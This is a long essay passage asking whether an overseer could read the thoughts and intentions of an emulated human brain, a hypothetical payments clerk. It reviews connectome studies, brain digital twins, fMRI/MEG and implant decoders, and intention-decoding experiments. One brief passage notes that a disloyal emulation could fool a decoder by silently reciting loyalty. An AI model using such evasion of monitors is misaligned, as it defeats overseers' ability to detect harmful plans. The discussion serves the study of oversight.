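The roundworm *C. elegans* is a natural test of how much a wiring diagram can explain. It has so few neurons, and its diagram has been established for so long, that it should be the easiest animal to explain from its connections. However, the original diagram left a gap in the nerve cord along the belly, which *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* discusses.

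In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) checked the diagram against living worms. They engineered the worms so that a spot of light could activate a single neuron while a microscope tracked calcium, a sign of activity, in the others. They activated another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm. Their combined recordings from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Under a strict statistical test, activating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity in 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%.

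They then simulated the responses that the wiring should produce. They took the strength of each connection from the anatomy, estimated from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits, and let signals travel along every path. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly, but the predictions were poor overall. R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Many directly connected pairs showed no response. When the researchers adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to match their measurements, without adding any, the fit improved but remained poor.

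Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release chemicals, including small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. A wiring diagram does not show this extrasynaptic signalling. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release many of these chemicals. In the mutants, a smaller share of neuron pairs responded, and activity matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well.

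The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron. In normal worms all three responded strongly, while in the mutants the responses were weak or absent. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only by extrasynaptic signals, some of which act in less than a second.

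The experiment has limits. The worms were held still, and the engineered strain normally crawls at a fifth of the usual speed or less. The simulation may also have failed partly because of wrong assumptions about timing and other properties of neurons. Larger claims about extrasynaptic signalling need even more caution. Barry Bentley reported at Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) that synapses connect only about 1% of the worm neuron pairs whose activity is correlated. But two neurons can be correlated because a third drives both, so the other 99% are not necessarily signalling to each other through the fluid.

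The worm can still be modeled. Randi and colleagues predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better from measured responses than from the wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a more recent model that reproduces activity in neurons that control forward and backward movement. The wiring becomes much more useful when researchers combine it with recordings of neural activity.

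For an overseer, this counts in favour of networks. A network's code specifies every calculation through which one unit influences another. An emulation faithful enough to behave like the original would probably have to include drifting chemicals as well as synapses, so an overseer who traced a decision back through the synapses alone could miss its cause. The overseer could repeat the worm experiment on the emulation to find out which neurons affect which. At 30 seconds per neuron, activating each of 86 billion neurons once would take about 82,000 years of emulated time, though copies of the emulation could share the work. The resulting map of influences still wouldn't show what any of the activity is about.

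### Models that predict without explaining

Some neuroscientists now put prediction first by building digital twins, models fitted to recordings of a brain so that they predict its responses without necessarily copying its mechanism. Researchers typically record the brain's activity while presenting pictures, sounds or films, train an artificial network to predict that activity, and then test the network on new material. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a twin of the mouse visual cortex that Andreas Tolias and colleagues made from recordings of mice watching action films. The twin can predict how the neurons would respond to new images.

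In March 2026 Meta released a human version, TRIBE v2, which *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls "a digital twin of human neural activity". Meta trained it on over 1,000 hours of functional MRI scans of 720 people. According to the technical paper, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), it predicts responses to new material and in new people several times more accurately than the older, linear models. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* gives a correlation of about 0.4 between predicted and measured group responses on the cleanest data. This means the model explains about 16% of the variation, although some of the rest is measurement noise that no model could predict.

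Stanford University announced a more ambitious project on 2 November 2026. Its researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging over five years from roughly 100 people, or around 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). They will use a powerful MRI scanner to locate brain activity to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors worn on the head to time it to the millisecond. In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them.

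Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes the super-resolution hypothesis, which is that a model that has to match a person's scans, magnetic recordings and behaviour all at once may represent brain activity in finer detail than any of them, rivalling recordings from inside the skull. This could work if only a few fine-grained patterns of activity fit all the data. But a millimetre of cortex contains so many neurons that very different patterns could produce the same scan, and the model might settle on the wrong one. The team plans to test the model's predictions on new conditions, on other groups' data and against simpler models. Checking the fine detail would require comparing it with recordings from implanted electrodes.

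Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they also discussed whether understanding the brain requires a model of the body. The worm brain that appeared to walk in a fly's body shows why this question matters, because the ability to walk was in neither the worm's neurons nor the fly's legs.

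The optimists' best evidence is that these models carry over between animals, related brain areas and similar tasks. An essay in The Transmitter takes this as a sign that brains share something like an alphabet and a grammar. Such regularities would help an overseer use one model on many emulations, but they would not reveal what the activity means. Similarly, a codebreaker could learn to predict the next symbol in an undeciphered script without knowing what the text is about.

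Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". The neuroscientist Tatiana Engel points out in Nautilus that a model can predict data well and still contain features that the real system lacks. Others hope that more work on the models will yield explanations. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) acknowledges that the models were not built to explain the brain, but proposes experimenting on them as biologists experiment on mice. In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, Wang proposes building the brain's wiring and cell types into the model so that its parts correspond to parts of the brain.

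Another essay in The Transmitter identifies the missing step as compression, which means reducing a mass of data to an idea that people can teach and use in other fields. One such idea began as an account of how people make simple perceptual decisions and later explained why single neurons gradually become more active before a choice. But if Lillicrap and Kording are right, some brain functions can't be compressed this way, and a model that predicts them well may be the best anyone can get.

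An overseer of an emulation would gain little from prediction alone, because the overseer can already run a copy and watch what the clerk's neurons do when an unguarded account appears on the screen. A twin might need less computation, but it would be less accurate, and its own workings would need explaining too.

In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) conjectures that a model trained only to predict an animal's neural activity and behaviour could become indistinguishable from the animal, even in its conscious states, without anyone having explained the mechanism. Mitelut estimates that recording from 128 sites in each of 15 rodents for two years would yield on the order of 100 trillion data points, similar to a rough estimate of the text used to train GPT-4. If the conjecture held for people, engineers could copy a mind without scanning its synapses. The copy would be a trained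 network whose variables need not correspond to anyone's neurons, so the overseer would have to interpret it like any other network.

### From activity to meaning

An overseer lacks a map from brain activity to meaning. For a given pattern of firing in the clerk's brain, the map would have to identify both the content of the thought and the clerk's attitude to it. It would also have to work on thoughts unlike those used to build it, since the clerk's first plan to steal would be a new kind of thought.

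Making such a map requires already knowing what some of the signals are for. In the chip experiment, Jonas and Kording could tell that one component of the activity followed the clock only because they compared the components with a list of 25 signals whose purposes they knew. Nobody has a list like this for a human brain, but researchers can start to make one by recording people while they see, hear or say known things, as they do to train decoders.

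A project proposed at the 2023 Foresight workshop, the Neural Pretty-Printer, was named after programs that lay out computer code so that people can read it. According to Foresight Institute, it would have converted artificial networks into detailed Hodgkin–Huxley models and drawn them as neurons and synapses. Its planners would have judged the conversion by whether the new version gave the same outputs as the original. The conversion would not have assigned a meaning to anything in either version. The planners asked for $750,000 over six months, and the project came fourth in a vote that awarded small grants to the top three. It could still make a good successor to the microprocessor test, because researchers could convert a network whose function they knew and see whether their methods for studying brains recovered that function.

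## Decoding what a person sees, imagines and says silently

By 2026, decoders trained on brain recordings with known content could describe a video that someone was remembering and recover most of the words that someone was typing. Implanted electrodes had also picked up whole sentences that people said silently. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had told the person what to watch, type or think. An overseer would want to know the payments clerk's spontaneous thoughts, and decoders have recovered only fragments of thoughts of that kind.

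### From scans to sentences

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) turned brain scans of people watching videos into written descriptions. Six people each spent about 17 hours on the experiments, mostly watching 2,180 short silent videos in an fMRI scanner. Other people wrote 20 captions for each video, and a language model converted each caption into a long list of numbers called semantic features, which are similar for captions with similar meanings. The data for each video then included its captions' features and the brain activity in tens of thousands of voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain.

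An encoding model predicts brain activity from features like these. It usually treats the activity of a voxel as a weighted sum of the features. A method called ridge regression finds the weights w that make the following total as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the voxel's measured activity during video i, and xᵢ is the list of features for that video. The first part adds up the squared prediction errors. The second part adds up the squared weights and multiplies the sum by λ, so a higher λ leads to smaller weights. The solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where each row of X holds the features of one video, y holds the measured activity and I is the identity matrix. The penalty on large weights matters most when a model has more inputs than examples. Without it, the model could fit the noise in its training data perfectly and then fail on new recordings. Researchers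 choose λ by testing several values on data they left out of the fitting.

A decoder can use an encoding model to test guesses. A language model proposes several ways a sentence might continue, the encoding model predicts the brain activity each one would produce, and the decoder keeps the candidates whose predictions best match the scan. Tang and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to recover the meaning of continuous speech that people heard in an fMRI scanner. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a 2026 survey by Yang, Duan and colleagues, reports that the output fell to chance when random scores replaced the brain data, so the results depended on the brain data as well as the language model.

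Horikawa ran the regression in the other direction, predicting each semantic feature from up to 50,000 voxels, and then searched for a text with matching features, starting from a meaningless placeholder. In each round, a second language model replaces or inserts words to make up to 125 new candidates, and the program keeps the five that best match the features decoded from the brain, with a small penalty for length. Over 100 rounds, the fragments grow into a sentence. The program repeats the search five times and keeps the best result, so it may try more than 60,000 candidates to describe one video.

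### How much of a sentence comes from the brain

A language model writes fluently whether or not the brain signal is any good, so fluent output is weak evidence that a decoder works. Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, made the balance between the two explicit. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), in which sensors around the head measure the brain's tiny magnetic fields. Their decoder gives each possible word w a score:

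S(w) = (1 − α)·B(w) + α·L(w)

B(w) measures how well the word fits the brain recording, and L(w) measures how probable the word is under a language model, given the preceding words. Both are standardized, with an average of 0 across the vocabulary. The researchers choose α, which runs from 0 (brain only) to 1 (language model only).

Suppose the payments clerk silently says "I'll send the money to Malta". For the last word, "Malta" gets a brain score of 1.2 and a language score of −0.4, while "payroll" gets 0.6 and 1.5.

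| α | Score for "Malta" | Score for "payroll" | Decoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Malta |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | Malta |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.05 | payroll |
| 1 | −0.40 | 1.50 | payroll |

With any α above 0.24, the overseer reads that the clerk is thinking about payroll, although the brain recording points to Malta. This kind of error is bad for an overseer because language models assign higher probability to what people ordinarily say, and a plan to steal is unusual. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review of speech implants, similarly warns that language models can bias the output towards probable text and away from what the person meant.

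A sentence decoded by Meta's Brain2Qwerty shows the same division of labour in real data. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, recorded volunteers as they typed Spanish sentences they had just memorized. One was EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). From half a second of brain activity around each keystroke, the decoder's first stage produced EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII, with 10 of the 27 letters wrong. A second stage, which takes the whole sentence into account, reduced the errors to five. A language model that had learned which characters tend to follow one another then corrected them all. It also corrected two typing mistakes the volunteer had made, so the final output was the sentence the volunteer had memorized rather than the one they typed.

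The 2026 version of Brain2Qwerty gets 39% of words wrong. *Myovox* (2026) reports that the part that reads the brain gets 55% wrong by itself, a simple model of word sequences lowers this to 43%, and a large language model to 39%. Roughly a quarter of the correct words therefore depend on the language models.

Researchers can check for this problem by removing the brain signal. When Maghsoudi and colleagues trained a version of their decoder only on the language model's features, it scored above chance even on a recording of all zeros, because it fell back on common words. Also training it to match the sound of the speech removed the effect. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) replaced the MEG signals with synthetic ones that kept only the timing of the data. Brain2Qwerty's accuracy on individual characters fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to the chance level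 of 3.45%, so it does rely on brain activity. Whole-word decoders did better on the synthetic signals, which suggests that some of their apparent success came from the timing of the words.

Horikawa checked whether the language model was imposing sensible word order on a jumble of decoded concepts. The decoded features matched the generated description better than they matched versions of it with the words rearranged. When Horikawa trained the decoders on captions with scrambled word order, the output was scrambled too. The brain data therefore seem to contain some information about who did what to whom. But the videos mostly showed ordinary scenes, and Horikawa acknowledges that the method might fail on an unusual one, such as a man biting a dog.

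### Scenes, seen and remembered

Researchers have reconstructed pictures from fMRI for well over a decade. *Consciousness and the Invention of Morel* describes early work by Miyawaki and colleagues, who recovered simple images from a set of 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones (about 10³⁰), using a single trial for each. Other groups later reconstructed films. In *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022) describe a 2017 decoder that produced fuzzy black-and-white versions of the videos people were watching. They warn against concluding that the same technique could capture every thought. A viewer's visual areas respond to an image that the researcher can compare with the reconstruction, but when someone imagines an image, the researcher has no original to check the reconstruction against.

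Horikawa tested seen and remembered scenes with the same 72 videos, none of which had been used to train the decoders. To score a description, the program compared it with the captions of the right video and 99 others. When people were watching the videos, it picked the right one about 50% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. In the memory test, participants read a short description of a video, closed their eyes and replayed the video in their minds. The decoders had been trained only on people watching videos, but the program still picked the right one almost 40% of the time for the best participants, and less often for the others.

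The decoder might have been picking up the written cue instead of the memory, but when Horikawa tried decoding brain activity from the period when participants were reading the cue, accuracy for most of them was much closer to chance. Leaving out the brain's language areas also made little difference for either seen or remembered videos. Being able to decode without those areas matters to an overseer because the clerk might picture a theft without putting it into words.

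### Typed words and silent ones

Brain2Qwerty gives the best results for decoding sentences without surgery. The first version, tested on 35 volunteers, got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% wrong with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. For the second version, Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine people for 10 hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in total (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) gives an average word accuracy of 61%, compared with 8% for other non-invasive methods. Accuracy for the best participant was 78%. Each doubling of the data improved accuracy by about the same amount.

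These decoders mostly read finger movements. When the first version got a letter wrong, the letter it chose tended to be close to the right one on the keyboard, and its internal representations separated keys typed with the left hand from those typed with the right. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) notes that the second version needs a room-sized scanner and learns from typing, which its intended users cannot do.

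Non-invasive decoding is much less accurate when the person isn't typing. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* reports that its system was the first to beat chance on standard measures when turning such recordings into text. Newer decoders often get close to the meaning of individual words. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, the top guesses for "night" were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". Decoders do worse on whole sentences. In an example from *Margin-Regularized Structured Semantic Alignment for Brain-Language Correspondence* (2026), the original sentence describes a man pushing past a servant and rushing into a drawing room. In the decoded version, a woman "rushed around the tongue and rushed into the middle mask". An overseer relying on that version would have been wrong about both who was acting and what they were doing.

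The best evidence on silent speech comes from implanted electrodes. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people with severe paralysis or speech impairments who had electrode arrays in the part of the brain that controls speech movements. Three of them tested a system that decoded sentences as they said them silently. The system had been trained on up to an hour of silent speech and on earlier recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got 14% to 33% of words wrong. Two of the three also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates of 26% to 54%. For attempted speech with a vocabulary of that size, the 2026 review of speech implants gives an error rate of about 10%, based on recordings from one of the four participants.

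Kunz and colleagues then looked for silent speech that they had not asked for. One participant had to remember a sequence of three arrows and reproduce it with a joystick. The electrodes carried information about every arrow, but not when there was only one arrow to remember or when the participant copied a drawing that required the same movements. This suggests that the participant was silently repeating words such as "up, right, up". Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as they counted. But when the researchers asked people to think about a favourite food or a film quotation, most of the decoded text was gibberish. The researchers did not publish this text because they could not tell how well it represented anyone's thoughts.

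They also found that trying to say a word and imagining saying it produced similar patterns of activity, though the average activity across words shifted between the two along a direction they call motor intent. An overseer would need a similar signal to tell a plan from a fantasy, but motor intent only shows whether a person is trying to move their mouth. The clerk could seriously plan a theft in silent speech without intending to speak.

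### Why accuracy falls from perception to thought

Comparing error rates between these studies would be misleading, because an implanted electrode picks up far more detail than a scanner. But some of the studies tested the same people on stronger and weaker forms of the same content.

| Study and task | Stronger form | Weaker form | Chance or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horikawa: pick the video from 100 | Seen: about 50% | Remembered: nearly 40% in the best participants | 1% |
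| Maghsoudi and colleagues: name the word in a poem | Heard: 14.2% | Imagined: 7.1% | About 4% |
| Kunz and colleagues: name one of seven words (one participant) | Attempted aloud: 97.9% | Imagined as movement: 72.6% | 14.3% |

Maghsoudi and colleagues analysed recordings of 13 trained musicians, who listened to two 27-second poems ten times each and imagined them equally often. That provided only nine minutes of listening data and nine minutes of imagining data per person. The decoder's task was made much easier because it was given the start and end of each word and chose only among words in the two poems. Even so, it outperformed a control decoder trained on mismatched data by about 10 percentage points for heard words and only 3 for imagined ones.

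Part of the reason is that imagination produces a weaker signal. Kunz and colleagues found that imagined words produced much the same pattern of activity as attempted words, but weaker. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, asked eight people to repeat syllables in a soft or loud inner voice, and found more activity in speech areas when the voice seemed louder. The quiet, half-formed remarks that people make to themselves may therefore be harder to detect than the deliberate silent speech of an experiment.

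Timing is the other difficulty. A recording of a poem has the same rhythm every time, so a researcher knows which word goes with which moment of brain activity. Someone imagining the poem may speed up, hesitate or skip a line without anyone noticing. As the brain signal becomes less reliable, the best setting for α rises, so the decoder relies more on its guesses about ordinary language and less on evidence from the person. For heard words, Maghsoudi and colleagues got better results when they ranked the decoder's shortlist using brain activity alone than when they used the language model alone. For imagined words, the language model alone did better.

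Decoding performance drops most when people think without instructions. Kunz and colleagues could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from any participant's free thought, although the same electrodes and the same kind of decoder had worked on sentences the researchers chose. They suggest that decoding may be limited to thoughts that people put into definite words, such as counting or recalling a lyric. Some people may rarely think that way in private.

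### Which results count as reading a mind

Rathkopf and colleagues set out four conditions for genuine mind reading with brain recordings. Researchers must identify the content of someone's thought. They must do so by predicting something about the experiment, such as which picture the person is looking at. The person must not intentionally produce conventional symbols, such as words or agreed signals, during the test. The algorithm that makes the prediction must receive only brain data as input.

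On this definition, a decoder that only distinguishes pictures of faces from pictures of houses is already reading minds, and researchers have been doing this since about 2001. Frank Tong and Michael Pratte proposed a stricter standard, under which the decoded information must be private and impossible to guess just by glancing at the stimulus. Rathkopf and colleagues reply that nobody could check a decoder's answer about something wholly private, and that no principled line separates easy guesses from hard ones. This is persuasive as a point about definitions, but an overseer still wants information that meets the stricter standard. The emulation's input log already contains everything on the clerk's screen, so a decoder that reports what the clerk is looking at adds nothing.

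Brain2Qwerty fails the test despite its accuracy, because people produce symbols intentionally when they type. Rathkopf and colleagues would also exclude a device that intercepts the brain's commands to the speech muscles, provided the person controls those signals on purpose. That probably rules out the silent sentences in Kunz and colleagues' study, which participants produced deliberately for the decoder to read. Horikawa's descriptions of seen and remembered videos qualify, and so does the decoding of words that people hear or read. The arrow and counting experiments are less clear. People may count on purpose, but the participants were not trying to communicate. I would include these experiments, because the condition is meant to rule out communication.

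The ban on intentional symbols also has a practical use. If a decoder reads only what people choose to say silently, a disloyal clerk could mislead an overseer by silently reciting a pledge of loyalty. The systems with the highest scores mostly read attempts to communicate, because their makers want to help people who cannot speak or move. An overseer needs decoders for thoughts that the clerk is not trying to share, and those decoders are the least accurate.

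Among experiments that qualify, Rathkopf and colleagues judge proficiency by how finely the decoder distinguishes thoughts, how far its test differs from its training, how little the thought depends on the stimulus, and how little the prediction depends on background knowledge. Horikawa's memory test does fairly well on the first three, but the language models add a lot of background knowledge. Rathkopf and colleagues also argue that a person can always have a more complex thought than an experiment can distinguish. A decoder that can tell a chair from a table may miss that the person is thinking about a Barcelona chair and who designed it.

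### What read access would and would not fix

Some of these failures come from the sensor. Each fMRI image mixes the effects of all the words heard over several seconds, as *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* explains. MEG is fast enough to follow single words, but its signals are so noisy that Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *The Semantic Bottleneck*, decode the meaning of a whole sentence instead. Implanted electrodes give cleaner signals, but only from a few small patches of the brain. Read access to an emulation would remove these limits, but a faint inner remark might still be hard to pick out from the rest of the clerk's brain activity.

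Other failures come from the labels, the researcher's record of what the person was seeing or thinking during each stretch of activity. Horikawa's descriptions rarely mention emotions. The participants may well have felt some, but the caption writers had instructions to describe only what was visible, so a better scanner would not have helped. Kunz and colleagues trained one decoder on attempted speech alone, and it also responded to silent speech. They trained another with the silent sentences labelled as silence, and it mostly did not respond to them. The electrodes were the same, so the difference came from the labels.

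Hardly any labels exist for unprompted thought. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) says that a large, labelled set of inner monologues would be ideal for training, and recommends substituting easier tasks such as silent reading. Experiments can sometimes get labels in other ways. Rathkopf and colleagues describe one in which people wore cameras around their necks for three weeks. Later, their brain activity showed with almost perfect accuracy whether a photograph came from their own camera or someone else's. An emulation's input log could serve as a perfect camera of this kind, and would give an overseer excellent labels for what the clerk had seen and heard, but not for what the clerk had privately thought about it.

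Read access could worsen the shortage of labels. Horikawa had about 2,100 training videos and up to 50,000 voxels, or about 24 per video. With the same videos and all 86 billion neurons, an overseer would have about 41 million neurons per video, and far more ways to fit a meaningless pattern. Grouping neurons or choosing a smaller set would help, but the overseer would have to know which ones to choose. Collecting more labels would also be expensive. At Damon Binder's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, repeating Horikawa's 17 hours of experiments on one emulation would cost about $680,000.

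Labels also depend on cooperation. So far, decoding has needed people willing to lie still for hours, pay attention and imagine what the researchers asked them to. Horikawa notes that this requirement may protect privacy for now, though better methods of sharing decoders between people could weaken that protection. An emulation could not stop an overseer from recording its activity. But if the overseer asked the clerk to imagine stealing and the clerk thought about something else, even a perfect recording would be mislabeled.

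## Decoding intentions and detecting lies

Researchers can use an emulation's input log to label what the payments clerk sees, but not what the clerk intends. To decode an intention, they have to get the label by asking the person or waiting to see what the person does. Both methods work best for small choices that people carry out within seconds and have no reason to hide, and nearly all the experiments have used such choices.

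### What a decoder would have to find

Philosophers distinguish an intention to do something later from the intention in an action already under way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes someone who intends to write a book review but has not opened the book. This is "pure intending", because the person has taken no steps toward the review. The clerk could intend to empty an account next month and spend today reconciling invoices like everyone else.

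The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions of this kind as elements of partial plans, which guide a person's later reasoning. A clerk who has decided to steal next month stops considering whether to do it, starts working out how, and turns down a holiday that would clash with it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that people rationally resist reopening a settled plan, often out of habit and without deliberation. So a plan may persist for weeks while the person rarely thinks about it, and for most of that time it would be as hard to decode as a disposition.

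What someone intends also depends on what they believe. Suppose the clerk is about to send money to an account in Malta. If the clerk thinks the account belongs to a supplier, this is ordinary work, but if the clerk secretly owns the account, it is theft. The keystrokes and most of the plan are the same in both cases. Intentions can also be conditional. The clerk might intend to steal only if the auditor goes on leave, and a decoder that missed this condition would misreport the intention.

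A minority of philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, doubt that intentions are mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Thompson holds that to intend something is to be already on the way to doing it, however slight the progress. If he is right, an overseer could not find an intention in a single saved state of an emulation, just as a photograph of a woman in the street cannot show that she is walking home. The overseer would need a record of what came before and after, which the emulation could supply. Most philosophers, however, think of intentions as mental states, and the experiments below are based on that view.

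### Adding or subtracting

*Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (Haynes, Sakai and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known attempt to decode a hidden intention. Eight people each lay in an fMRI scanner. When the word "select" appeared, the person privately chose to add or subtract, then held the choice in mind for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds. Two numbers then appeared, followed by a screen with four possible answers, one right for addition and one for subtraction. The researchers inferred the chosen operation from the person's answer and used it to label the brain activity recorded during the wait.

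A decoder reading the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, a small region at the front and middle of the brain, identified the choice 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The answers appeared in random positions, so people could not prepare a finger movement during the wait that the decoder might have picked up. The two choices differed in the pattern of activity across the region's voxels, not in its overall level of activity. Once people began the arithmetic, the same region no longer revealed the choice, but another one further back did. An overseer who had found where the clerk holds a plan might therefore lose track of it when the clerk started to act.

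A choice between two options is a very easy case for decoding. BioEd Online's *I know what you're thinking* raises the question of whether predictions would beat chance with ten options. Read access to an emulated brain would probably help, because a finer pattern may well separate more options. But the labels would still come from behavior, as they did for Haynes and colleagues, who knew what each person had intended only because the person did it a few seconds later.

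The content of the intention matters too. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* reports that an fMRI decoder could identify what people intended to do when it was trained and tested in the same context. It still worked when people had a different reason for the same choice, but failed when the context changed. This is a problem for the overseer, who would have to train a decoder on harmless intentions in ordinary work and then use it to look for an intention to steal in circumstances that have never arisen. fMRI may be too coarse to pick up a signal that carries over between contexts, but nobody has shown that such a signal exists.

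### Choices decoded before people knew of them

In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues at the same laboratory published *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*. They asked people to watch a stream of letters that changed every half second, and to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. Each person then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. By this measure, people made nearly 89% of their decisions within a second before the press. Yet from 7 seconds before the decision, activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted which button the person would choose. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so the researchers put the true lead at up to 10 seconds.

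The accuracy was about 60%, with chance again at 50%. Bode, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011) and got 57%. In 2013 the group predicted choices between adding and subtracting up to 4 seconds ahead, again with about 60% accuracy.

Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, objected that people are bad at choosing randomly. For example, someone who has just pressed left tends to press right next. If a trace of the last choice lingers in the brain, a decoder could use it to guess the next one without detecting any intention. Lages and Jaworska repeated both tasks without a scanner and trained a program to predict each choice from the one before. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential dependencies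 between trials in free choice tasks*, then did the same with the original participants' choices.

| Task | Accuracy from brain activity | Accuracy from the previous choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right button, before awareness | About 60% (Soon and colleagues); 57% (Bode and colleagues) | 61.6% (Lages and Jaworska); 64% (Allefeld and colleagues) |
| Add or subtract, during the wait | 71% (Haynes and colleagues) | 64.1% (Lages and Jaworska) |
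| Add or subtract, before awareness | About 60% (the 2013 experiment) | 62% (Allefeld and colleagues) |

Even a short series of choices that looks random can be predictable. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, give the example S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S, where A is addition and S is subtraction. Each appears five times, but S follows A three times out of five, and A follows S three times out of four. A program that always predicts a switch gets six of the last nine choices right. If it guesses the first choice by coin toss, it averages 65% across all ten.

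*The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017) sets out the group's replies. A trace of the previous choice should fade with time, but the decoder's accuracy rose as the next choice approached. When the researchers used the decoder to identify the previous choice instead of the next one, it did no better than chance. Soon also argues that the trace would have to be implausibly clear. If the last choice predicts the next 64% of the time, and a decoder recovers the last choice with accuracy q, its accuracy for the next choice is 0.64q + 0.36(1 − q). To reach 60%, q would have to be about 86%. Decoders reading the motor cortex while people were pressing the buttons were less than 80% accurate.

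That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the brain decoders worked on activity averaged over many choices. Allefeld and colleagues warn against comparing the decoders' accuracy directly with that of predictions of single choices. The test with the previous choice is more convincing. Lages and Jaworska accept that their results are not grounds for dismissing the original findings. On balance, the early signal is probably real, but it is weak. The selection of participants also limits how far the findings generalize. The original researchers tested 36 people, scanned 14 whose left and right presses were roughly balanced, and analysed 12.

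Given this dispute, an overseer should compare a brain-based test of the clerk with guesses based on the clerk's past conduct, which may be much better than a coin toss. Lages and colleagues recommend checking the decoder separately after each kind of previous choice, so that habit doesn't inflate its measured accuracy.

### A leaning or a decision

Even a real early signal may not be a decision. The argument began with the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage over the motor areas that Benjamin Libet and colleagues found starting a few hundred milliseconds before people reported deciding to move. Many readers concluded that the brain had decided first. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, examine a rival explanation by Aaron Schurger and colleagues, in which a quantity x builds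 up in small steps until it reaches a threshold and triggers the movement:

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

Here I is a constant push from having agreed to move at some point, k is the rate at which the build-up leaks away, and Δt is the length of a step. With the values that Schurger's group fitted, the push alone never quite brings x to the threshold, so random fluctuations determine when the movement happens. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity leading up to it. Because x was high just before every movement, the average shows a smooth rise. This rise looks like an early decision being carried out, although the timing of each movement was not settled until the end.

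Bogler and colleagues think people have read too much into this model. The evidence for random fluctuations is only indirect, a version with no randomness during the build-up can fit the data about as well, and the constant push contributes more than the noise. The model also has only one threshold, for one movement, so it explains when someone moves but not, as it stands, how a scanner could tell left from right. Soon suggests that two latent intentions may compete, each building up until one wins and becomes conscious. If so, the decoder was detecting which intention was ahead.

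An overseer who acted on such a signal would be accusing the clerk of only an inclination. *Free will beyond confusion*, a paper on criminal law, points out that Libet took the readiness potential to mark only the initiation of a movement, which need not lead to the act. Someone may want to pour juice over another person's sweater and not do it. With read access, an overseer who knew which neurons to watch could follow the competition neuron by neuron and see when it ended, but an early lead would still not mean that the clerk had committed to the act.

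### Recording from single neurons

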